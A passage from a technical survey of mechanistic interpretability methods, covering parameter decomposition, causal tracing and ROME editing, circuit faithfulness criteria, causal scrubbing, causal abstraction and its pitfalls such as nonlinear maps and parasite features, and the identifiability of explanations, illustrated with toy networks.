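SPD also needs less memory, because each APD component is as large as the whole network. The two methods gave different results for the model with 50 neurons. APD split the matrix from the neurons to the output into about 100 components, one for each function, while SPD found 50 pieces that were all active together, which amounts to a single component. Bushnaq and colleagues think a badly chosen k caused APD's result. This is plausible, but they also say they did not know at first which answer was right, so the toy model was not an independent check for this matrix.

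Importance in this sense differs from dependence. When two pieces back each other up, as in the OR gate, at least one must count as important even though changing either one alone wouldn't change the output.

### Decomposing a language model

APD and SPD were developed on toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* later extended SPD to a whole language model, a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. Decomposing 24 weight matrices yielded about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 were important at any given position in a text.

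The main addition was a search for the most damaging ablations of supposedly unimportant components, alongside the random ones. The paper explains the need for a strict test with a deliberately useless decomposition. For each training input, one could invent a component that gives the right output on that input, call it important there, and call everything else unimportant. The important component would always reproduce the output, even though nobody had examined how the network works. Requiring the output to stay the same under any combination of the other components rules this out, because adding back those invented for other inputs would change it.

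The decomposition meets this requirement only in part, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also notes. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging ablations and 40.2 after 320 steps, so ablating some combinations of "unimportant" pieces changes the predictions greatly. The paper argues that complete robustness may be an unreasonable requirement, because a search for damaging ablations can add up tiny amounts of interference from many pieces that do nothing useful. It leaves open how much robustness is enough.

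Even without an adversarial search, keeping only the pieces with an importance above 0 raised the prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training.

The size of a circuit also depends on how strictly it is tested. To close an angle bracket, 14 pieces were enough to predict the right symbol when the others were ablated together, but the same 14 failed completely when the search selected which of the others to ablate. The larger circuit that passed included pieces in several attention layers that the small one left out. The paper also uses gradients to draw the connections between pieces. It acknowledges that gradients can understate an effect when attention is saturated, so SPD's reason for abandoning them still applies to these connections.

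### Learning which components to keep

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, also learn importance from interventions, but they learn an order of priority for a whole task instead of a separate score for each input. Their method starts by giving every component a score of 0, then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a random budget k and a pair of prompts with different answers.
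2. Convert the scores to shares between 0 and 1 that add up to k, by adding the same constant to every score and applying an S-shaped function.
3. Run the model on one prompt, blending each component's value with its value on the other prompt. A component with a share of 0.95 keeps 95% of its own value.
4. Adjust the scores to make the original answer more likely.

If four components have scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3 and the budget is 2, their shares are about 0.95, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.05. A larger budget raises every share, so smaller circuits fit inside larger ones, and one training run covers all sizes.

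In the OR gate, this procedure would rank neurons a and b above c, whereas ablating one neuron at a time does not. Nothing in the procedure would favour a over b, because the output depends only on the sum of their shares. Arora and colleagues prove that after one training step the method's scores match, on average, a version of integrated gradients, which is a gradient attribution method. Further training moves the scores away from that match.

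The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and tasks such as IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. It keeps the highest-ranked components, replaces the rest with their values on another prompt, and measures how much of the logit difference remains. Averaged over circuit sizes, the method scored 5.6 on the official test, and the next best entry scored 1.95.

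The score of 5.6 is weaker as evidence about mechanisms than as a benchmark result. A circuit that matched the intact model at every size would score about 1, so the selected components must have produced a much larger logit difference than the whole model does. The method was evidently good at leaving out components that oppose the answer, but those components are part of how the model normally works. Arora and colleagues note that the measure has no upper limit and add a second measure based on the share of answers preserved, with more weight on small circuits. On the second measure, their method was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on which kind of component they ranked.

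Researchers attribute behaviour to weights by comparing two versions of a model instead of two prompts. In one such test, a small share of the weights that fine-tuning had changed accounted for most of the model's refusals and had little effect on the other abilities measured.

### Causal tracing and the ROME edit

If researchers know which part of a network is responsible for a fact, editing that part seems a natural way to change the fact. Kevin Meng and colleagues took this approach in 2022, when they introduced causal tracing, a method for locating facts, and ROME, a method for editing them. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues test whether causal tracing is a good guide to where to edit.

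Causal tracing is a form of denoising. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at one position in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns. If it rises to 0.5, the tracing effect is (0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or about 0.54. Meng and colleagues found that the average effect was largest for MLPs in early to middle layers.

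ROME then changes one weight matrix in one MLP. It treats the matrix as a memory that returns a stored value when it receives a matching key, such as the representation of a subject. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) returns (2, 1) for the key (1, 0). To make it return (0, 3) instead, we can add the rank-one matrix with rows (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The key (0, 1) still returns (1, 2), but the key (1, 1), which overlaps with the edited one, now returns (1, 5) instead of (3, 3). ROME uses statistics about other subjects to limit such unintended changes.

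### Whether tracing predicts where an edit will work

Hase and colleagues studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already produced correctly. For each fact, they traced where the information appeared in the model and used ROME at several layers to make it give a false answer. They measured success by how far the false answer's probability rose, as a share of the largest possible rise.

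If a fact is best edited where tracing locates it, a larger tracing effect at a layer should predict a more successful edit there. At layer 6, which ROME uses by default, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts also had their largest tracing effects outside the layers people normally edit.

| What predicts ROME's success | Variance explained |
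|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. The figure for the choice of layer is probably high mainly because ROME worked poorly at the last layer.

Other tests make it hard to dismiss the finding on these grounds. Hase and colleagues tried three more editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one layer or five, and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer now explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Locating facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them gave similar results, so the weaknesses of noise as a form of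 corruption can't fully explain the finding.

The clearest positive relationship appeared when the model was trained to give the right answer despite the same noise that causal tracing adds. This task has little practical use, but it tests nearly the same thing as the tracing experiment. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variance, and choosing an early-to-middle layer for every fact still worked better than choosing layers by tracing.

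### When an edit works at many locations

Researchers also use edits to confirm that they have found the right location. Hase and colleagues cite Damai Dai and colleagues, who in 2022 linked particular facts to "knowledge neurons". To check the link, Dai and colleagues raised or lowered those neurons' activations and measured whether the model expressed the fact more or less strongly. This shows that the neurons can affect the model's expression of the fact, but other neurons might do so equally well.

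Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested other locations. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Following an earlier study, they used probes to select the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. They then added to each head the difference between its average activations on the two kinds of answer. This made the model's answers more truthful while keeping them informative, and worked far better than the same procedure on 16 random sets of 16 heads.

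This result is weaker evidence that truthfulness has a location than it seems. The added directions came from the same activations as the probes, so a head with poor probe accuracy would also tend to get a poor direction. Wang and Veitch therefore used fine-tuning to search for the best edit at each set of heads. The best edit at the selected heads worked about as well as unrestricted fine-tuning, but the best edit at random heads often did too. When they edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, five of the edits matched unrestricted fine-tuning, and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy.

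Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence about location. This is convincing for edits optimised by training, which have the same weakness as DAS directions, but less so for edits made without optimisation. The simple edit did distinguish the selected heads from random ones. Wang and Veitch's explanation, that the directions were worse at the random heads, is reasonable, but they did not isolate that effect. The selected heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which depend on the probabilities the model assigns to given answers and not on the text it writes. The heads may therefore have some connection to how the model evaluates answers, even if they have no special influence on what it writes.

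### Cases where a location helps

Tracing did help Meng and colleagues with some choices. Hase and colleagues point out that it drew attention to MLP activations at the last token of the subject's name, and that ROME works better on average with that token than with others. The negative result is therefore about choosing a layer for a particular fact, and doesn't show that knowledge of a mechanism is useless for editing.

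*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives a more recent example. One rank-one piece of the decomposed language model responded to the opening characters of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to colons elsewhere. The researchers kept the direction the piece responds to and replaced the direction it writes to with one that strongly favoured the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

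They compared this with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds a small trained change to a weight matrix. LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less than the manual edit did. The researchers say they picked this task because the model had a few pieces devoted to emoticons. Knowing where those pieces were let them make a fairly precise edit without further training, but they first had to decompose the model, which was a much larger job.

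*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) defends localisation for a different purpose, which is to make unlearning and editing more robust. Separating three causal roles that the word "responsible" can cover helps explain why location might matter more there. A weight stores a fact if removing the weight makes the model lose the fact. An activation carries the fact on a given run if restoring the activation brings back the answer. A part of the network controls the answer if some change to that part would produce the desired answer.

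Suppose an early layer adds 3 to the score for "Seattle" over "Rome", a later layer adds 0, and the model outputs "Seattle" whenever the total is positive. Causal tracing would correctly identify the early layer as the source of the answer. But editing the later layer to add −5 makes the total −2, so the model outputs "Rome", even though the later layer contributed nothing to the original answer. Hase and colleagues explain their results in much the same way, suggesting that an edit at one layer can override information built up at others. They find this somewhat surprising, because layers are not interchangeable and each depends on receiving the right input from those before it.

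Overriding the fact may be enough if the aim is only to change the model's output. It may not be enough for unlearning, because in the example the early layer still adds 3, and anything that undoes the later edit brings "Seattle" back. Hase and colleagues tested erasing facts and found tracing no more useful there. But they scored the edited model's responses to the original prompt, paraphrases of it and questions about similar subjects. They did not measure how easily someone could recover the fact afterwards, which is where editing the weights that store it would be most likely to make a difference.

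## What makes a causal explanation faithful

A faithful explanation describes how the network produces its output. Someone can control a behaviour without having such an explanation, for example by editing a late layer to override a fact that an early layer supplied. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg argued in 2020 that researchers should keep faithfulness separate from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. If a chatbot writes out sensible steps but reaches its answer another way, its explanation is plausible but unfaithful. The full list of a network's weights and activations is faithful, but too long for anyone to learn much from it.

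Checking whether an explanation is faithful requires comparing it with the network, whereas people can judge its plausibility just by reading it. Most proposals for this comparison use the explanation to predict the results of interventions and then check the predictions. They differ in which interventions count, and in how freely a researcher may match the terms of the explanation to parts of the network.

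### Interventions that resemble training

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, set two conditions. Agreement means that the explanation's scores predict the effect of each intervention to within a chosen tolerance ξ:

|actual change in the logit − predicted change| ≤ ξ

Validity means that training prepared the model for the intervention. Suppose an explanation says that the word "Needle" adds 2.0 to the logit for "Seattle", and hiding the word lowers the logit by 1.9. With a tolerance of 0.2, the explanation passes on agreement, but whether it passes on validity depends on how the model was trained. Guide Labs, where Madsen and colleagues work, trained the language model Steerling-8B to fill in hidden tokens, so a hidden word is a familiar kind of input for it. A model that has only read complete text has to extrapolate, and part of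 the 1.9 may come from the unfamiliar input rather than from losing the word.

The validity condition addresses the concern about dormant pathways by ruling out any intervention that puts the model in an unfamiliar state, whatever the result. But it also rules out most of the evidence in the field. For example, GPT-2 small's training never involved replacing head 9.9's output with its output on another sentence, so under this definition no experiment that does this could show that an explanation of the model is faithful.

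That seems too strict as a general rule. In the three-neuron network, no input gives a = 0 and b = 1, but the formula still gives an output of 1 for those values, and an explanation that predicts this is right about the network. Validity matters more when an intervention is meant to represent something else, such as the absence of a word, or when a result from an altered run is meant to describe an ordinary run.

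Madsen and colleagues also write that probes, gradients and sparse autoencoders violate agreement. This is too sweeping as a finding, because researchers can measure agreement, and attribution patching had a median error of only about 5% for attention heads in GPT-2 small. Their more careful claim is that ordinary training does not guarantee agreement.

Steerling-8B guarantees a faithful explanation for one step. Just before the output, the model expresses its state as a sum of concepts plus a remainder, so each logit is a sum too. If "sport" contributes 1.5, "travel" 0.8 and the remainder 0.4, the logit is 2.7, and removing "sport" leaves exactly 1.2. Direct logit attribution uses the same arithmetic, and neither method explains how earlier layers computed the "sport" contribution. The label may also be incomplete, because if the "sport" variable also carries information about gender, the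 prediction of 1.2 is still exact but the label is misleading. Madsen and colleagues therefore also require that the labels be accurate and that the concepts account for a set share of the output. They don't claim that this makes the whole model understandable.

### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

The usual criteria for circuits come from Wang and colleagues' study of indirect object identification (IOI). Let F(S) be the mean logit difference when the researcher ablates every component outside a set S. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and C∖K the circuit without the components in K.

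- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| is small for every subset K of the circuit.
- Minimality: for every component v in the circuit, there is some subset K of the others for which |F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))| is large.

Faithfulness here is narrower and more technical than the general idea, because it compares only the outputs of the circuit and the model. A circuit is complete if removing the same parts from it and from the model affects both in the same way. It is minimal if each of its parts makes a difference in at least one case.

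The OR gate shows why one criterion isn't enough. The table uses an input of 1 and zero ablation, with the output y instead of the logit difference.

| Circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes |
| a and b | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| a, b and c | Yes | Yes | No |
| c | No | No | No |

Suppose either of two neurons, a and b, is enough to make a network output 1. A circuit containing only a also outputs 1, so it passes the test of faithfulness. But removing a changes the circuit's output to 0, while the whole network still outputs 1 because of b. The circuit therefore fails the test of completeness, which shows that it omits a redundant neuron that the faithfulness test did not detect.

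Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) kept 87% of the model's logit difference, falling 0.46 short of 3.56. Completeness was harder to establish, because the circuit and the model must behave alike when any subset of the circuit's heads is removed from both. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could test only some of them, and a search for the worst cases found large gaps between the circuit and the model.

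All three criteria depend on what replaces the ablated values. Suppose the inputs 0 and 1 are equally common, so that a and b each have a mean of 0.5. With mean ablation, a and b still add up to 1 and the output is 1. The circuit that contains only c, which has no outgoing connections, therefore scores as perfectly faithful on an input of 1. Testing it on an input of 0 would reveal the mistake, because the output would still be 1. Zero ablation instead makes this useless circuit look perfect on an input of 0.

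The choice of ablation method probably matters in GPT-2 small too. Wang and colleagues ablated with means and found the gap of 0.46. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated with values from corrupted prompts and found a drop of 1.44 for the same 26 heads, about three times as large. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so the ablation method may not explain the whole difference.

Researchers often report a ratio instead of a gap:

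(F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Here F(∅) is the result of ablating everything. The ratio measures how much of the difference between a fully ablated model and an intact one the circuit restores. In the example with mean ablation, the numerator and denominator are both 0, so the ratio is undefined, and the researcher can at least see that the test can't distinguish a good circuit from a bad one.

A ratio can exceed 1, as Arora and colleagues' benchmark score of 5.6 did. Wang and colleagues count a gap in either direction, so by their criterion a circuit with several times the model's logit difference is unfaithful.

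### Causal scrubbing

A circuit says which components matter but not what they do. Someone may also claim that a head tells later heads only whether the repeated name comes first or second in the sentence, whatever the names are. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests claims of this kind by changing everything that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant:

1. Write the hypothesis as a small graph that shows which component carries out each step and which features of the prompt that step depends on.
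2. For each component in the graph, pick at random another prompt that agrees with the original on those features, and use the component's value from there. If the repeated name comes first in the original, the head in the example can take its value from any prompt in which the repeated name comes first.
3. For everything the hypothesis leaves out, use values from unrelated prompts.
4. Work backwards from the output and make a separate choice for each connection, so that a component's inputs can come from several prompts.
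5. Repeat this over many prompts and compare the average loss with that of the intact model.

If the loss hardly rises, the supposedly irrelevant details can vary without harming the model's average performance. For the OR gate, one hypothesis is that a carries the input and b doesn't matter. When the input is 1, resampling b doesn't change the output. When the input is 0, the resampled b is 1 half the time, which makes the output wrong, so overall accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. Scrubbing therefore rejects the circuit containing only a, although that circuit passed the faithfulness test for an input of 1.

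A hypothesis that explains little can still pass a resampling test. If it treats every detail of the prompt as relevant, there is nothing to resample, so the loss can't change.

An average can also hide real effects. Suppose one component adds 1 to a model's logit difference on half the prompts and subtracts 1 on the other half, while the rest of the model always contributes 3. The logit difference is then 4 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half. If a hypothesis leaves this component out, scrubbing resamples its value at random. The logit difference is still 4 in half the runs and 2 in the rest, so the average loss doesn't change, even though the component affects the output on every prompt. Comparing outputs prompt by prompt would reveal the error, because about half of them change by 2.

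### A network that adds three numbers

Causal abstraction requires a closer match. The hypothesis is an algorithm that a researcher can run separately from the network, and every intervention on one of the algorithm's variables should have the same result as the matching intervention on the network.

An introduction to the subject from the Stanford AI Lab uses a network that adds three numbers correctly and has three hidden neurons, L1, L2 and L3. The hypothesis is that the network first adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum S, then adds the third. To test whether L3 holds S:

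1. Run the algorithm on (1, 3, 5). It computes S = 4 and outputs 9.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6). It computes S = 9 and outputs 15.
3. Run it on (1, 3, 5) again but set S to 9. It outputs 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Run the network on (1, 3, 5), but give L3 its value from the run on (4, 5, 6).
5. Check whether the network also outputs 14.

If L3 is the sum of the first two numbers, L1 is a copy of the third, and the output is L1 + L3, then the network and the algorithm give the same output after every such patch, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%.

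Suppose that in another network L1 is the sum of the first and third numbers and L3 is a copy of the second. This network also always adds correctly. But patching L3 changes its value from 3 to 5, and the output is 6 + 5 = 11 instead of 14. The prediction is correct only when both inputs have the same first number, so with random digits the IIA is about 10%. The hypothesis is therefore wrong about how this network gets its answers.

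The strictest definition, constructive abstraction, requires agreement under interventions and also assigns each variable of the algorithm its own separate group of neurons, as in the assignment of S to L3. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement alone doesn't determine where in the network each variable is represented.

The steps of an algorithm seldom correspond to separate sets of neurons in a trained network. A common test case is the hierarchical equality task, in which a network sees two pairs of objects and must answer "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) report in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that an earlier study could not assign these steps to separate sets of neurons,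 but could assign them to separate parts of the activation space after rotating it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such rotations. A function that redescribes activations in this way is called an alignment map.

### The case for causal abstraction as the standard

Researchers already have every low-level causal fact about a neural network but still don't understand it, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) note in *Causal Abstraction*. They need an explanation people can follow and some assurance that it reflects how the network works. Causal abstraction defines when a simple algorithm correctly simplifies a complicated system. Scientists have also applied the idea to weather patterns and brains, but researchers can test such claims much more strictly in a neural network because they can measure and change every variable exactly.

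The theory also describes seemingly unrelated methods in common terms. In simple activation patching, the hypothesis is an algorithm with a single variable between input and output. Geiger and colleagues also describe path patching, ablation, causal scrubbing and sparse autoencoders in these terms. Faithfulness can be a matter of degree. An algorithm with an IIA of 90% can count as an approximate abstraction of the network if the researcher states which interventions the figure averages over.

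Because IIA is an average, a score of 90% may mean that the algorithm is roughly right everywhere, or that it is exactly right on common inputs and useless on rare ones. The difference matters to someone who wants to know whether a model refuses requests for the right reason.

The standard also faces an older philosophical problem. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that naive theories of computation are trivial, because one can map the states of almost any physical object to those of almost any program. Many philosophers thought the solution was to require the mapping to respect causes and counterfactuals, as causal abstraction does. Geiger, Harding and Icard go further and define implementation relative to a class of admissible maps, so whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps are allowed.

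### Matching any network to any algorithm

That decision turns out to matter a great deal. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers allow every invertible map, they can match any network to any algorithm for the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
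- From every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. Each input has its own activation, so the activation determines the input. The map computes the value that the algorithm's variable would have on that input and stores it in one coordinate of the new description, while the other coordinates hold everything else. A patch replaces that coordinate and creates a combination that may not correspond to any input. The map must convert this combination back into an activation, and by the third assumption there is one from which the network produces the output that the algorithm predicts. The map therefore performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only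 has to give different inputs different activations and be able to produce every output.

The adding network shows why distinct activations matter. If its hidden layer holds only the sum of the first two numbers and a copy of the third, the inputs (1, 3, 5) and (2, 2, 5) produce the same activations. No map could then match these activations to an algorithm that starts by adding the first and third numbers, because that sum is 6 for one input and 7 for the other. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost surely give different inputs different activations, if rounding is ignored.

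A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so they also trained maps. For the hierarchical equality task, they used a small three-layer network. With linear maps, the IIA for the algorithm that checks each pair was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, as previous work had found. With flexible nonlinear maps, it was close to perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the choice of map. Even when the network was untrained, the best nonlinear map reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

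They repeated the test on IOI with Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. Nonlinear maps reached perfect or nearly perfect IIA in models with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. The maps also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task, though less accurately than with the random models.

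These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. But they fall short of it when the algorithm's variable is the identity of the first object. In that case, the IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, and Sutter and colleagues think their maps were not flexible enough. So in practice, maps of the size they trained can't match every algorithm to every network.

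### Replies to the theorem

One reply is that a good map should work on inputs unlike those it was fitted to. The proof in effect uses a lookup table, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting. In a further IOI experiment, they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, and the IIA was low. The map had probably learned to make the model produce each particular name. Testing on new names, subjects or sentence structures is therefore a much better check than testing on a random held-out sample.

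Another reply is to compare the result with that for a network that can't have the mechanism, much as Hewitt and Liang compared probes with control tasks. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer nonlinear map had almost perfect IIA at every stage of training, so its IIA is no evidence of what the model has learned. A linear map's IIA is much more informative, because it came close to perfect only for the fully trained model and rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. But it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that the linear map had also learned part of the task.

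Many researchers allow only simple maps. DAS in its usual form allows only rotations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that never lengthen a vector. Researchers justify linear maps with the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, which later layers can read with a weighted sum. If so, the next layer couldn't easily use a variable that takes a long nonlinear calculation to find.

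The evidence for this idea is mixed. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that takes a nonlinear form, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use one. But Sutter and colleagues count the way language models arrange the days of the week on a circle as nonlinear. The disagreement is partly about what "nonlinear" means. A circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can separate that plane from the other dimensions, even though no single direction within it gives the day. Linear maps can therefore find such a variable if they are allowed to use two dimensions.

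If some concepts do take a nonlinear form, researchers face the dilemma in Sutter and colleagues' title: linear maps will miss those concepts, while unrestricted maps will find anything. They advise deciding case by case, which is sensible but leaves the standard incomplete. An IIA score means little unless the researcher also reports which maps the search allowed.

### False matches with linear maps

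Even linear maps can produce false matches. Suppose the adding network's L1 copies the third number, L3 is the sum of the first two, and the output is L1 + L3. Let L2 copy the first number, although the output doesn't depend on it. Someone proposes that the network adds the first and third numbers, then the second. Describe the hidden layer by three new coordinates:

- T = L1 + L2, the sum of the first and third numbers
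- U = L3 − L2, the second number
- V = L2, the first number

This map is linear and invertible. On (1, 3, 5) the neurons are 5, 1 and 4, so T is 6, U is 3 and V is 1. On (4, 5, 6), T is 10. Patching T = 10 into the run on (1, 3, 5) and converting back to neuron values gives 9, 1 and 4, and the network outputs 13. The algorithm also gives 10 + 3 = 13, and the network and algorithm agree for every pair of inputs. The IIA is therefore 100%, but it depends on a neuron that no later part of the network uses.

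Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that something similar can happen in real models, even when the network reads the direction that supplies the information. If one direction separates the inputs by some property and another steers the output, a map can join the two so that a difference along the first produces a change along the second. They call the result a parasite feature.

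Their theorem gives conditions under which a linear map can do this. Suppose the states for masculine and feminine subjects are at least 4 apart along the separating direction and differ by at most 0.5 within each gender. Along the steering direction, every state is at −3, and the model prefers a singular verb below −1 and a plural one above 1. Moving a state from −3 to above 1 takes a push of just over 4, so the map has to multiply the difference between the genders by slightly more than 1. It multiplies differences within a gender by the same factor, so patches between two subjects of the same gender push a state by at most just over 0.5. That is too small to move it from −3 to −1, so these patches don't change the verb preference. Limiting how far a map may stretch a vector would block some of these cases, but the paper proves a similar theorem for rotations under stricter assumptions.

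*Parasite Features* tested this on Pythia-1B with a rule English doesn't have, under which "the man" takes a singular verb and "the woman" takes a plural one. The maps were rotations followed by a linear map on only two dimensions. They gave strong control over the verb, more than rotations alone did. Nobody would suppose the model follows this rule, so the result is a clear false positive.

Another test concerned a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark proposed that Llama 3.1 8B may keep a variable for whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers. If so, replacing that variable in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations failed to find the variable, but the slightly more flexible maps succeeded, which could have meant that the model did represent the carry.

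The evidence in *Parasite Features* suggests otherwise. In the two dimensions the map found, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but the perpendicular direction changed the answer. For genuine subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. With the same kind of map, the carry could also be made to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no sensible method of addition would do. This result is the most convincing because it shows that the search would also have confirmed absurd hypotheses.

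Deleting the two dimensions lowered accuracy on the sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is weaker evidence because, as the paper acknowledges, self-repair could hide the damage. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left accuracy at 99.12%, with a spread of 0.13 points, so the model may depend slightly more on these two dimensions than on others.

On the account that Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt, a part of a network represents a property only if it carries information about the property and the network uses that information. It must also be possible for the part to misrepresent the property. In a parasite feature, one direction carries the information and another has the effect, and only the researcher's map connects them. Researchers can't detect this from a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), because the patch itself makes the connection. They have to check separately whether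 a change along the direction that carries the information affects the output as the algorithm predicts.

### Explaining a substitute model

Researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025. To build one, researchers train a substitute for the model's MLPs rather than search the original network for a given algorithm. The substitute is made of units that are easier to interpret, and only a few are active at a time. For a particular prompt, researchers hold the attention weights at their original values and add the substitute's errors back as constants. Each unit's contribution to a later unit is then a simple product, and the graph shows the largest contributions.

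The graph describes the substitute exactly on that prompt, but matching the original network's outputs isn't enough to make it a faithful explanation of that network. In the OR gate, a and b are equal on every input, so a substitute with a single unit that copies a always gives the right output. Training favours substitutes with few active units, so it may leave b out. The graph then attributes the output entirely to a and predicts that setting a to 0 will change the output from 1 to 0. In the original network, the output stays at 1 because b is still 1.

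The substitute must therefore respond to changes as the original does, at least for the changes the explanation is about. The constants must also be small, since they stand for computation that the graph doesn't explain. The explanation also can't depend on why attention went where it did, because that is fixed in the graph. Researchers test the first condition by suppressing or amplifying a unit's direction in the original model and comparing the effect with the graph's prediction. In the OR gate, one such test on a would expose the error. The graph would pass a test on c despite its mistake about b, because c has no effect in either the graph or the network.

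## Whether the evidence must single out one mechanism

In the OR gate, a circuit with only neuron a gives the right outputs, and so does one with only neuron b, so passing that test is no reason to prefer either circuit. Researchers who report that a circuit is faithful have usually shown that it passes their tests, but not whether a rival explanation would pass them too.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, borrow the term "identifiable" from statistics for the second question. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards. If several meet them, the evidence has narrowed the possibilities to an equivalence class, a set of explanations it does not distinguish.

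### Three explanations of an OR gate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the OR gate as an example. Each candidate circuit keeps some neurons and holds the others at 0. In the circuit that contains only b, a is already 0, so setting it to 0 changes nothing.

| Test | Network | Only a | Only b | a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
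| Input 1, a set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, b set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three circuits match the network on the first two tests, so they belong to one equivalence class. Preferring the smallest circuit makes matters worse, because it discards the circuit that contains both a and b and leaves a tie between the two neurons. The paper proves that no rule that treats a and b alike can break this tie. Only the circuit with both neurons passes the last two tests, so those tests single it out.

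Evidence can settle some questions even when several explanations fit it. Joshi and colleagues call a quantity identifiable up to an equivalence class if it is the same for every explanation in the class and differs between classes. All three circuits that pass the first two tests contain a or b, so those tests show that at least one of the two is needed, but not whether a is needed.

The set of mechanisms that the evidence cannot tell apart also depends on which tests are available. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same, so nobody could tell them apart without a magnet.

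### Counting the explanations of a small network

To find out how large such a class can be, Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them has two layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept those that always gave the right answer. For each one, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the neurons' activations.

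Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR. The first checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The second checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either holds. They tried to match the steps of each algorithm to groups of neurons, and kept the matches with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

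| What they looked for | Number found |
|---|---|
| Circuits with perfect accuracy | 85 |
| Readings of those circuits as logic gates | 45,543 |
| Perfect matches for the two algorithms | 159 |

Both algorithms had perfect matches, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

The same neuron can be interpreted as different logic gates. Its activation can take many values, but a gate outputs only 0 or 1, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off above which the activation counts as 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. With a cut-off of 0.2 the neuron computes OR, and with a cut-off of 0.7 it computes AND.

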